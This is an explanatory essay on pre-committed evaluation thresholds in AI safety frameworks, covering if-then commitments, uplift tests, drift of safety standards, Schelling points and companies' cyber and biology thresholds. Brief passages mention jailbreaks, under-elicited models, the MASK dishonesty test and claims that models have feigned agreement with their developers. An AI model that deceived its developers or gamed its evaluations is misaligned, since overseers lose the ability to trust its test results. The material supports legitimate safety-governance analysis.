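# Pre-specified evaluation thresholds in AI safety: whether they keep standards from eroding, and how arbitrary they are

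## What an evaluation threshold is and what it triggers

In AI safety, an evaluation threshold is a test result that a developer commits, before the test, to treat as evidence that a model has, or may have, a dangerous ability. The tests are called evaluations. They are structured trials of what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as answering a list of virology questions or trying to break into a practice computer network. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable models run evaluations before they release a new one. Many have also published a safety framework, a policy on how the company tests for severe risks and what it does about them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

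Developers want such a rule because they do not choose a large model's abilities one by one. They train it with more data and computing power than its predecessor and then find out what it can do. Anthropic has compared this to a car industry in which any new car might turn out to have a dangerous power that nobody put there. Although a company cannot say in advance which model will be too dangerous to release as it stands, it can say which finding would lead it to judge a model too dangerous, and what it would then do. Such a promise is usually called an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place before the company goes on. As long as no model can do X, the company has to do little more than test.

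### From a feared harm to a safeguard

Several steps of reasoning connect the harm that people fear to the safeguard that a test result triggers, and they are easiest to see in a single case. Holden Karnofsky worked with the testing organisation METR on if-then commitments in 2023 and explained them the next year in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute on international affairs. His example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, and he returned to it in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and through the marriage has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

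Karnofsky begins with the harm, arguing that someone with the right training could make and release certain chemical or biological weapons on a modest budget and without rare materials. Such a person might also be able to coach a novice through the work by exchanging messages and photographs. Few people have the training, and fewer would want to use it that way, but a model as good as a human expert could coach anyone with access to it. Since estimates of the losses from COVID-19 run to trillions of dollars, he thinks damage on that scale is plausible. He concedes that experts dispute how easy biological weapons are to make, and that tighter control of supplies such as synthetic DNA might stop an attacker no matter how good the advice is.

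The next step is to decide how much of that harm, at what probability, is too much. This limit is called a risk threshold. A full risk threshold puts a number on both the harm and its probability, such as a maximum yearly chance of an attack that kills more than a thousand people. Karnofsky gives numbers only for the harm. He looked for threats with a "nontrivial" likelihood of damage above $100 billion, or a "substantial" likelihood of damage above $10 billion. He used these figures only to decide which abilities deserve a commitment, and did not propose them as a cap on the risk from any one model.

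Nobody can directly measure the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, so the limit has to be restated as a description of something the model can do. This is a capability threshold, an ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Karnofsky calls it a tripwire capability, or tripwire. In his example, the model can advise a person as effectively as a human expert could. The person has a college education, a moderate amount of time and money, and no deep expertise, but with the model's help has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon that could plausibly do catastrophic damage. Karnofsky suggests that a moderate amount might be $50,000 and six months, and a substantial chance more than 10 per cent, and he invites others to adjust these figures.

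A description in words still needs a test. The ideal experiment would recruit people who fit the description, set them to make the weapon, give the model to some of them and withhold it from the rest, and compare the results. The difference is uplift: how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. No one can run that experiment, for obvious reasons, so Karnofsky goes through the substitutes:

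- Volunteers could attempt the hardest laboratory steps on a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties.
- A human expert could play the part of the future model over a messaging service, which would reveal where advice helps most, and researchers could then turn the transcripts into quick automatic tests.
- Cheapest of all, and most common when he wrote, developers could put questions about chemistry and biology to the model and mark the answers.

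The evaluation threshold is the score or success rate at which the developer will act. Karnofsky asks whether the participants would succeed "a reasonably high percentage of the time" and outperform the control group, but he does not give a specific figure.

If the model has the ability, the developer must have two safeguards in place. First, it may release the model only in a form from which a determined person would reliably fail to extract the dangerous advice. This was difficult in 2024, when users could "jailbreak" most models by using certain patterns of dialogue to get them to comply with requests they had learned to refuse. Second, the developer must protect the model's weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up a trained model, so that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal them. Anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer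 that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even store it.

So the example contains published numbers for the damage, the novice's means and the novice's odds, but only judgement connects them. No calculation leads from $10 billion to a 10 per cent chance of success, or from 10 per cent to a mark on a biology quiz. Karnofsky calls his estimates of damage rough and says that none of the threat analysis behind his tripwires had yet reached the stage of an in-depth public report. The companies had disclosed less. In December 2024 he observed that all of them had presented their thresholds without explaining how they arrived at them, though he did not fault them for this, since waiting for thorough research might have taken years. A year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), OpenAI had still not said how it defined its thresholds,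 and Google DeepMind attributed its own to "ongoing analysis" but gave few details of it.

### Reading a test result

A capability threshold concerns unmitigated risk, the risk a model would pose without added safeguards, so a model that crosses one may still be safe enough to release. That decision depends on residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Both ideas appear in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen companies agreed to in May 2024. Each company undertook to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how it chose them, and to develop or deploy a model further only if it judged that the residual risk would stay below them. If no safeguard could achieve this, the companies promised, in the words of the UK government's announcement, to "not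 develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments were voluntary, and each company was to decide for itself which risks were intolerable, after taking advice from its home government where appropriate.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, explains that some frameworks prescribe a set of safeguards for each threshold, while others call for a second assessment of overall risk after the safeguards are in place. OpenAI's first framework, of December 2023, took the second approach. It graded risk as low, medium, high or critical both before and after mitigation. Under this framework, OpenAI could deploy a model only if the grade after mitigation was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or below.

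An estimate of unmitigated risk is of little use unless the testers have got the model to do its best. Their effort to do this is called elicitation, and it can include better prompts, access to tools, extra training for the task, and using a version of the model that does not refuse. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. In early 2024, Anthropic's new Claude 3 Opus did worse than an older model on some experimental tests of biological design, and the company suspected that it had under-elicited the new model. Scores can also overstate a model's ability if it has met similar questions in training and memorised the answers.

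Most evaluations are deliberately easier than the task people fear. A model that cannot answer textbook questions on virology can hardly coach a novice through making a virus, so failing the easy test rules out the danger, provided the elicitation was good. Passing does not show that the model is dangerous, so a pass need not trigger safeguards at once. For the Claude 3 models, Anthropic set a low threshold and said that if a model passed, it would consult experts and read the transcripts closely to determine whether the model was dangerous or the threshold was too cautious.

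This works as long as models fail the tests. Once they pass, the developer needs harder ones, and the Frontier Model Forum describes a progression. A developer can first compare the new model with an older one that it has already judged safe. If the new model is stronger, the developer can test whether it can supply a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as laboratory technique. If no bottleneck remains, novices can work through a simulation of a large part of the attack, with and without the model. Karnofsky proposes preparing "limit evals" in advance, which are the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. In one, the model would guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the tripwire capability, but the developer would have no practical way to find out. He argues that the developer should then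 assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly.

Developers also leave a safety margin between the result that triggers action and the level they think dangerous. One reason is that a model keeps improving between tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy provided for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better methods as well as more computation. It aimed to have the tests trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the level of concern. A model that just missed the trigger at one test would have four times the effective compute by the next, and would still be short of the dangerous level by a factor of one and a half. This margin rests on a forecast, because someone has to decide what a model would score with a sixth of the effective compute needed to make it a competent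 weapons adviser. Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests for the same purpose, with alert thresholds that a model can pass before it reaches the capability threshold itself. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed the alert threshold for cyber attacks, according to the model card quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*.

### From a proposal to a dozen frameworks

The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team is now METR, first suggested such policies, and Anthropic was the first major developer to publish one. That policy, dated 19 September 2023, committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to comply with its own safety procedures, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*. A week later METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general scheme. METR did not expect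 voluntary commitments to be enough. It also accepted that a developer that had tried everything else might keep scaling because its rivals did, if it told its staff, its board and the authorities that this was no longer safe. OpenAI published a trial framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds. High requires safeguards before deployment, and Critical requires them during development as well. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026. In May of that year OpenAI added a separate document on legal requirements and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. By August it was rewriting the framework too, after finding that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*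 (2026).

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (9 December 2025 edition) compares the twelve policies that companies had published. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Only those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 contain all three. Seven companies say they intend to bring out a model's full ability in tests. xAI is not among them, although it relies more than most on numerical thresholds, which are less reliable when testers make less effort to bring out that ability. These counts show whether a policy contains a provision, not how strict the provision is. The edition was still the latest in METR's list of posts in April 2026, and it covers the version of Anthropic's policy from before the rewrite.

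Opinion about these thresholds divides roughly four ways. Supporters hold that a limit fixed and published early keeps a developer from relaxing its safety standards under pressure from deadlines, revenue and competition. Others find the limits arbitrary, because abilities grow gradually and the cut-offs do not follow from any agreed level of risk. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* opens with a similar comparison, to hot days that add up to a heatwave. A third group thinks a binding threshold distorts a developer's judgement, since so much depends on whether a model is over the line that the developer pays less attention to how dangerous the model is overall. A fourth group wants firm limits but would have someone other than the developers set them, because a company that writes its own threshold can also move it.

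## The case for fixing thresholds before the results come in

Supporters of setting thresholds early begin with the claim that safety standards in any organisation can fall a long way without anyone deciding to lower them. If this is true of AI developers, a developer's sincerity when it writes its policy is a poor guide to what it will accept three years later, when it has a model to sell.

### How a standard slips

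*Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), by the industrial safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, gives one account of the process. Rasmussen describes work as limited by bankruptcy, intolerable workload and unsafe practice. Within those limits, people are free to try small changes to their routines, which he compares to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers press for lower costs and workers look for less effort, so over time the changes move the work away from bankruptcy and overload and towards the edge of what is safe. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while they last.

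Hazardous plants have several layers of protection, which makes the drift hard to notice. If a crew skips one check, nothing happens because the other layers still hold, but other departments may be skipping checks too. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, people in different parts of the shipping company were each trying to save time or money in their own area, and none of them could see how the savings combined. Rasmussen interprets the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl the same way. All these cases ended badly, so they cannot show how often an organisation drifts and then stops in time. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* later turned his account into a computer simulation, which reproduced the drift. The pressures he describes would therefore be enough to cause it, but the simulation starts from his assumptions, so it is not evidence that they hold in real companies.

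Production pressure, the effect of deadlines, revenue and competition on safety decisions, explains the direction of the drift but not why competent people accept each step. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan looks for an explanation in the decisions that led NASA to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and those that preceded the loss of Columbia in 2003. For years before each accident, engineers had found damage that the design did not allow for, first to the seals in the booster rockets and later from foam that broke off the fuel tank. The process was much the same each time. Engineers reported the damage, managers formally recognised it as a possible danger, a review examined the evidence, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The next review then used the accepted damage as its standard.

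The flight record made the damage easier to accept. When a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, engineers believed they had fixed the fault. Some incidents seemed too odd to happen again, while others became so common that engineers took them as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as expected. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers added a heat-resistant putty to protect the seals, and because the shuttles kept coming back, NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book on the patient-safety website PSNet, describes a culture in which people played down or explained away unwelcome test results. Vaughan calls the process in which repeated exceptions to a standard become the new standard the normalisation of deviance.

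Everyone at NASA knew about both problems, Vaughan writes, so concealment does little to explain why the agency tolerated them. NASA grounded the shuttle for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but the faults it tolerated were ambiguous, and investigating them thoroughly would have delayed the schedule. NASA held a formal review before every launch, open to all and adversarial by design, but the reviewers relied on the project team for their information, so they endorsed each new exception. Following all the rules made staff more convinced that they had done everything possible for safety.

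A borderline evaluation result is similarly ambiguous, and a developer could move far from its original standard in small steps. Suppose it has said that a model needs stronger safeguards if it completes more than 50 per cent of the tasks in some test. Shortly before a release date, a model scores 54 per cent. The managers reason that every test has a margin of error, and they raise the limit to 55. The next model scores 59. Because the company has already released a model that scored 54 and nothing went wrong, the managers see 59 as a small step and raise the limit to 60. They could use the same reasoning to raise it again for each of the next three models.

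| Model | Score | Limit in force | Points over that limit | Points over the original 50% | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 50% | 4 | 4 | 55% |
| 2 | 59% | 55% | 4 | 9 | 60% |
| 3 | 64% | 60% | 4 | 14 | 65% |
| 4 | 69% | 65% | 4 | 19 | 70% |
| 5 | 74% | 70% | 4 | 24 | 75% |

After five exceptions, the limit has risen from 50 to 75 per cent. The company never considered a 25-point rise as a single decision, and might well have refused one. The uneventful releases are also less reassuring than they look. If each release carried an independent 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the company would still have about a 77 per cent chance of getting through all five unharmed.

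### What a published number changes

A company that sets its threshold a year ahead does not know which model will cross it or how much revenue will depend on that model. Once the results arrive, it knows both, and if the model scores 54, it can set the threshold at 55 so that the model stays below it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) therefore recommends that the people involved agree on capability thresholds while designing an evaluation. Disagreement at that stage can complicate the work, but it does far less damage than a dispute over what the finished results mean.

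Early agreement is also easier to get. In his Carnegie primer, Karnofsky points out that people who expect a dangerous ability very soon and people who never expect it can sign the same commitment, because the first group expects it to bring important safeguards before long and the second expects little more than some testing. Once a model has the ability, their forecasts no longer differ, and one side has to give something up to reach agreement. An early commitment also gives the company time to prepare. Anthropic said its own had forced several teams to hire faster.

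A threshold fixed in advance shifts the burden of proof. Without one, an employee who wants to delay a release must show that the model is dangerous. Engineers were in that position before the Challenger launch. Columbia Magazine recounts that they warned about the cold but lacked the data to persuade managers that it was unsafe to fly. With a threshold, a manager who wants to go ahead must explain why the company should do something it had said it would not do. This makes little difference when the evidence is clear, but when it is ambiguous, whoever has the burden of proof will usually lose.

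Staff and outsiders can hold a company to its threshold only if they can tell when a model has crossed it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's policy for naming the biology benchmarks it will use without saying what accuracy would cause concern. The policy sets no such level for any other test it mentions, so an outsider who knew all the scores could not tell whether the developer had broken its commitment. Stating the levels would solve that part of the problem, but outsiders would still depend on someone to give them honest scores, the same dependence that Vaughan found at NASA.

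Critics can also object to a published threshold before any model has reached it. OpenAI's framework treats AI that speeds up AI research as a possible source of catastrophe. One of its two signs that a model has reached the Critical level is a fivefold acceleration of progress, sustained for several months. In 2026 a critic calculated that, if "several" means six, the field would make about three years' worth of progress at the old pace before this sign appeared. The critic also complained that OpenAI had not defined the unit of progress. If the company had kept its criteria private, nobody outside could have made either complaint until it announced a decision.

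Rasmussen would probably have approved of the publicity. He thought the most promising way to manage drift was to make the boundaries of safe operation visible to the people at work and let them learn to cope near those boundaries. He argued that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding an excessive margin, because people adapt to a margin and, under pressure, use it up unpredictably. This supports AI thresholds only in part, because a plant operator can learn from experience where control becomes difficult, while no developer has such experience with a catastrophic model. An evaluation threshold marks a guess about where the danger begins, with a safety margin added. On Rasmussen's reasoning, managers who do not know why the margin is there will treat it as slack.

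### The price of breaking a promise

A developer can adopt a policy sincerely and still abandon it. The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, describes the same difficulty between states in *The Art of Commitment*. Some governments bluff, but others make threats sincerely and then change their minds "when the chips were down". Schelling was concerned with how a country could make others believe it would fight. A developer similarly has to convince itself, its staff and its rivals that it will wait when its policy requires it.

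Some invented numbers illustrate the difficulty, with harms and losses in the same units, as the developer would count them. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold and the safeguards are not ready. Releasing it now would cause an expected harm of 25, meaning the size of the possible harms multiplied by their probabilities. When the developer wrote its policy, it expected to lose only 10 from a delay, so it sincerely planned to wait. By the time the model is finished, a rival has released something similar and customers are leaving, so the developer would lose 40 by waiting. The expected harm is still 25, so it releases the model.

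Now suppose that breaking a public promise would cost the developer another 20, because employees would resign, customers would trust it less and legislators would take an interest. Release now costs 25 + 20 = 45, and waiting costs 40, so it waits. If the cost of waiting climbs to 60, it releases the model anyway and pays the penalty. In general, with *H* for the expected harm, *P* for the penalty and *W* for the cost of waiting, the developer waits as long as

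*W* < *H* + *P*.

The promise has raised the pressure that the developer can withstand from 25 to 45. Above 45, the developer would still give in, because the harm it would suffer from breaking the promise is limited.

By the same formula, vague wording weakens a promise. If outsiders have only an even chance of noticing a breach, the expected penalty falls from 20 to 10, the breaking point falls to 35, and the developer releases at 40. If the developer counts only the harm that would fall on itself, and puts that at 5, the breaking point is 25 even with the full penalty. Small revisions can also weaken a promise. A developer that openly ignored its limit of 50 per cent might face the whole penalty of 20, whereas one that raised the limit to 55 in a new edition of its policy might face a penalty of only 1 or 2. Five such revisions could then bring a smaller total penalty than a single open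 breach and have the same result. For a threshold to prevent drift, people outside the company have to object to the first small change about as strongly as they would to a large one.

The promise works when the harm from delay is 40, but the result is uncomfortable because the developer waits even though its own latest figures imply that release would do less harm. Supporters have to argue that the latest figures are less trustworthy than the earlier ones, because people who badly want to release a model tend to find reasons to think it safe. This is plausible, and it fits the shuttle engineers' confidence in their repairs, but it will sometimes be false. The developer may have learned something since it made the promise, and waiting may mean real losses for people who would have used the model well.

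Many of those who have considered whether the penalty is large enough in practice doubt that it is. In the expert survey in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), several respondents thought that thresholds could help, especially against chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but several also doubted that a company facing competition would really halt development after a breach. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) predicts that competitive pressure would probably undermine companies' commitments even if they were perfectly specified. Karnofsky does not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities in the long run. These are only forecasts, but they agree with the arithmetic, because competition raises *W* and nothing in a voluntary policy guarantees that *P* will rise with it. Regulation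 could raise *P*. Some of the surveyed experts also thought that legally defined limits would foster useful norms inside companies, which might lead staff to treat a breach as out of the question instead of weighing the penalty against the benefit.

Schelling gives an example of this kind of commitment. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, people believed him because they did not expect him to reconsider whether fighting was still the right decision. A developer whose staff redo the calculation at every release is less credible, whatever the result. One way to avoid reopening the question is to set a limit that everybody recognises.

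### Why an arbitrary line can hold

A limit of 50 per cent can hold even though nobody can say why it is not 48 or 53. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) explains why, using two bargainers who would each rather concede than end up with no deal. Each will stand firm only at a point where they expect the other to stop pushing. Along a smooth range of possible deals, one point gives no more reason to stand firm than the next, so they tend to settle on something conspicuous, such as an equal split, a round number, a precedent or a river on the map. The only argument for that point may be "If not here, where?" Someone who has demanded 60 per cent can retreat to 50 and stand firm there, but if he retreats to 49, the other side will assume that he is going to keep conceding.

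Later writers call these places Schelling points. Their force comes from what people expect of one another, so a point can be arbitrary and still be the only one that works. One of Schelling's examples is the absence of gas warfare in the Second World War. The warring countries could have tried to allow gas only against soldiers or only in defence, and such a rule might have been fairer. But "no gas" avoided the questions of how much to allow, where and in what circumstances. Schelling adds that enemies may respect a limit partly because they cannot be sure of finding another in time if they break it.

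Engineers, managers, directors and outside critics of an AI company need to coordinate. An engineer who objects to a score of 51 per cent takes a risk, and wants to know that others will object too. If the company has published a limit of 50, they all know when to speak up, and they know that the others know. Publishing a number can have this effect even if nothing else makes the number stand out. Schelling describes a game in which two players win prizes only if they choose the same letter, but the value of each letter differs between them. Once one player has proposed R, it becomes the obvious choice for both. The other player may dislike R, but it is the only proposal, and refusing it mainly shows that he heard it.

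Scott Alexander applied the idea to a single person whose judgement changes over time. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, he imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. Gandhi could do a lot of good with the money and would still be very unlikely to kill anyone. After careful thought he might accept five pills. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth has already taken five, so he minds violence slightly less and is also comfortable with another 5 per cent. Repeating this eventually makes him a killer. He could avoid this by refusing even the first pill, but he would forgo the money. Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to swear in advance to stop at five or, if he does not trust his oath, to leave his most valuable possessions with a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. He then faces a penalty *P*,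 as the developer does, except that he has chosen its size himself.

The story fits the erosion of safety standards closely, because each exception changes the people who will judge the next one. According to Vaughan, people at NASA who had publicly accepted a risk became committed to that position, and newcomers who objected learned that "this is the way we do it here". A growing company also acquires staff, investors and customers who depend on the next release. The fence works by changing the choice a person faces. Alexander gives the example of playing a computer game late at night, when ten more minutes always seem worth having. If he has decided beforehand to stop at midnight, playing until 12:10 means giving up the only stopping point he is likely to respect, and he may well then play all night.

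The argument has two limits when applied to evaluation thresholds. First, Schelling thought people hold to differences of kind much better than to differences of degree. A score is a matter of degree, so 55 per cent is almost as conspicuous as 50. A threshold such as the first time a model completes a whole dangerous task without help would be closer to "no gas". Second, the argument supports drawing a line but does not show where to draw it. Gandhi chooses 95 per cent because it is the lowest level at which he still trusts himself. A fence at 96 would have worked as well, but one at 40 would have been useless to him. So the argument is a good reply to "why not 48 or 53?" but not to a critic who thinks the danger starts at 20 per cent.

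The critic who objected to OpenAI's fivefold acceleration proposed a replacement that relies on this reasoning. It uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model can complete half the time. Development would halt when an independent body judged that the horizon had reached two months. The critic chose two months because a good researcher working without AI needs about that long to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, will accept. If the horizon kept doubling about every three and a half months, developers would have roughly two years to prepare. The critic concedes that two months is "somewhat arbitrary" and possibly too permissive, but maintains that the principle of committing to something concrete in advance is not arbitrary.

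The proposal has some merit as a Schelling point, because "as long as a conference paper takes" is easier to remember and defend than a bare number like six or ten weeks. But measuring a two-month horizon directly would take a lot of work, since someone would have to devise many tasks of about that length and time skilled people on them. Extrapolating from shorter tasks would take less work, but it would leave room for the argument over ambiguous results that the fixed number is meant to prevent.

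### The commitments that nobody wrote in 2020

If standards have been slipping, we would expect developers to tolerate things now that would have stopped them a few years ago. Another writer on AI safety therefore proposes "retroactive if-then commitments", which are promises people might have drafted in 2020. One is to pause if an AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretended to share its developers' aims. The writer believes that AI models have now done everything on the imagined list, or come very close, and that companies should act as if they had made the promise. They would pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have put them fully in place. The writer counts near misses because companies should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, before anyone is certain.

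The thought experiment points to a kind of drift that a record of broken promises would miss, because it covers commitments that companies never made. But it is weak evidence that drift has occurred. The 2020 commitments are hypothetical, and someone who writes them afterwards can choose milestones that models have already passed. Early thresholds are meant to prevent people from setting the bar after seeing the results, though the usual concern is that they will set it too high rather than too low.

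A more serious reply is that people in 2020 would have set their thresholds too low because they did not know enough. They might have assumed that an AI able to feign agreement with its developers would be highly capable in every other way as well. If much less capable systems then showed the behaviour, a developer could reasonably conclude that the threshold had measured the wrong thing. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many current evaluations could "look ill-conceived after just another year or two of learning and iteration". He thought imperfect foresight was tolerable because very different threats call for some of the same protections, such as securing a model's weights against theft. A mistaken threshold that led a company to improve its security would still have done some good. This defence does not apply to the retroactive proposal, which asks for a general pause, because a pause would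 do harm if the alarm were false.

The people who revise a limit find it hard to tell whether they have learned something or lowered their standards. The shuttle engineers sincerely believed they had come to understand the damage they were seeing. The direction and timing of the changes can help an outsider judge. New knowledge should sometimes lead a developer to tighten a limit, whereas production pressure pushes only towards loosening it. In the worked example, every revision raised the limit, and each came after a score just above the existing one. A developer that had found a real flaw in its test, such as questions the model had memorised, could have published the evidence and corrected the limit before testing the next model.

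## The case that thresholds are arbitrary, and attempts to derive them from risk

Schelling's argument explains how people can hold a line that nobody can justify, but a line that is easy to hold may still be in the wrong place. Even if evaluations measured a model's abilities perfectly, critics who call the thresholds arbitrary would still have four complaints. A developer's duties change abruptly at the threshold even though risk grows gradually. The test measures something other than the harm people fear. The developer never explained where the number came from. And a number that made sense when the developer chose it may not make sense two years later. The usual reply is to derive the threshold from an estimate of risk, which addresses some of these complaints much better than others.

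### Why the model just below the line can be the riskiest

A developer might apply strong safeguards to any model that completes at least 50 per cent of the tasks in some test. If, for illustration, expected harm rises by one unit per percentage point and the safeguards prevent nine tenths of it, a model that scores 51 per cent gets the safeguards and causes about 5 units of expected harm, while a model that scores 49 per cent is released without them and causes 49. The most harmful release that the policy allows is therefore a model that scores just below the threshold.

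A second threshold would reduce the problem, whereas a lower threshold would only move it and a more accurate test would not help. If the developer adds lighter safeguards at 25 per cent, and these prevent half the harm, the worst permitted release causes about 25 units of harm instead of nearly 50. With more thresholds, the required safeguards would match the risk more closely, but the developer would have to justify a number for each threshold and maintain a separate set of safeguards for it.

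### The numbers that companies and governments chose

Few frameworks contain plain numbers, and the ones that do show how indirectly a number can relate to the harm it is meant to prevent. Magic, a company that builds AI models for programming, used a score on LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems, as a trigger in its AGI Readiness Policy. METR summarises the policy as a commitment not to deploy frontier coding models before testing them for dangerous abilities and putting mitigations in place. The score was a proxy for general ability rather than a measure of harm, on the assumption that a model good enough at code might be good enough at other things to warrant closer testing. That is a reasonable way to decide when to start testing, but it would miss a model that was mediocre at code and excellent at virology.

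xAI (2025) went further and used numbers to decide whether it could release a model at all. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 contained two limits. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI had written with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The limit on queries stood for the risk that the model would help someone to make a weapon. The limit on dishonesty stood for the risk that people would lose control of AI systems, which xAI thought a tendency to deceive might increase.

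xAI had also named the harm that it was most concerned to prevent, which was more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. It did not explain how a hundred deaths led to 1 in 20. The rate is hard to interpret even with perfect measurement, because it could describe two very different models. One answers the mildest twentieth of the queries and always refuses the rest. The other answers any query about once in twenty attempts, so that someone who tried the worst question twenty times would have a 64 per cent chance of getting an answer.

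*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an article on the website AI Lab Watch, objected more bluntly to the limit on dishonesty. It argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, meaning AI systems that do enormous damage in pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. If that is right, a limit of 1 in 10 would have been no more informative about that danger than xAI's limit of 1 in 2. The article also criticized how xAI used the limit. When the company released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, it wrote that the MASK results raised no serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The framework had made no exception for programming models, and xAI did not report whether the model met the limit on restricted queries.

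xAI (2026) no longer gives either number where it explains how it decides that a risk is acceptable. The edition that took effect on 30 June 2026 refers instead to risk tiers, safety margins and "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". This need not mean that the company's models have become more dangerous. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), that model refused almost all harmful requests in chat mode, even under adversarial attack. But a reader of the new framework has no published limit to compare with such a result.

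Governments chose a cruder proxy, the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its developer then has to meet stricter requirements. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report models above 10²⁶ operations. Critics have pointed out that neither limit rests on published evidence about where the danger begins, though both could in principle have been right despite differing by a factor of ten, because they triggered different duties.

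Compute limits also become predictably more lenient over time. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, observe that the link between compute and ability changes as algorithms become more efficient. If training became three times as efficient every year, a rate Anthropic uses as an example in its own policy, a model equal to one that once took 10²⁵ operations would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁴ the year after. It would fall below the European limit while being just as dangerous.

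Specialists disagree about compute limits more than about almost anything else to do with thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, drew responses from 166 of the 379 experts invited in autumn 2024. Most of those invited came from the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that some thresholds should use training compute scored 0.28, and answers to it varied more than answers to any other statement. Participants agreed much more firmly (1.20) that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. People from private companies leaned slightly against using compute to pick out models for further scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else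 leaned in favour (0.79).

Using compute to decide which models to test is easier to defend than using it to decide which to forbid. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, when it has no model to test. If the threshold is too low, some harmless models undergo unnecessary tests, but if it is too high, a dangerous model may go untested. A regulator that relied on compute alone would therefore take a much larger risk than one that also looked at abilities.

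### One model and three cyber thresholds

Most capability thresholds are worded descriptions, which avoid the oddity of a number like 1 in 20. If each description tracked the danger closely, companies worried about the same danger should set their thresholds at about the same level. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic worded their thresholds for cyber attacks in policies from April 2025 to February 2026.

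| Policy | What a model must do to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove a bottleneck to larger cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI, Critical | With tools but no human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction |
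| Google DeepMind | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold |

OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model would add compared with a world without generative AI. A model that could automate entire break-ins would count as High at OpenAI, but it would fall short of Google DeepMind's threshold if it added little expected harm because attackers could already do much the same with ordinary software. It is harder to imagine a model that meets only Google DeepMind's threshold, since one that caused severe extra harm through cyber attacks would probably have removed some bottleneck for attackers, and so count as High at OpenAI too.

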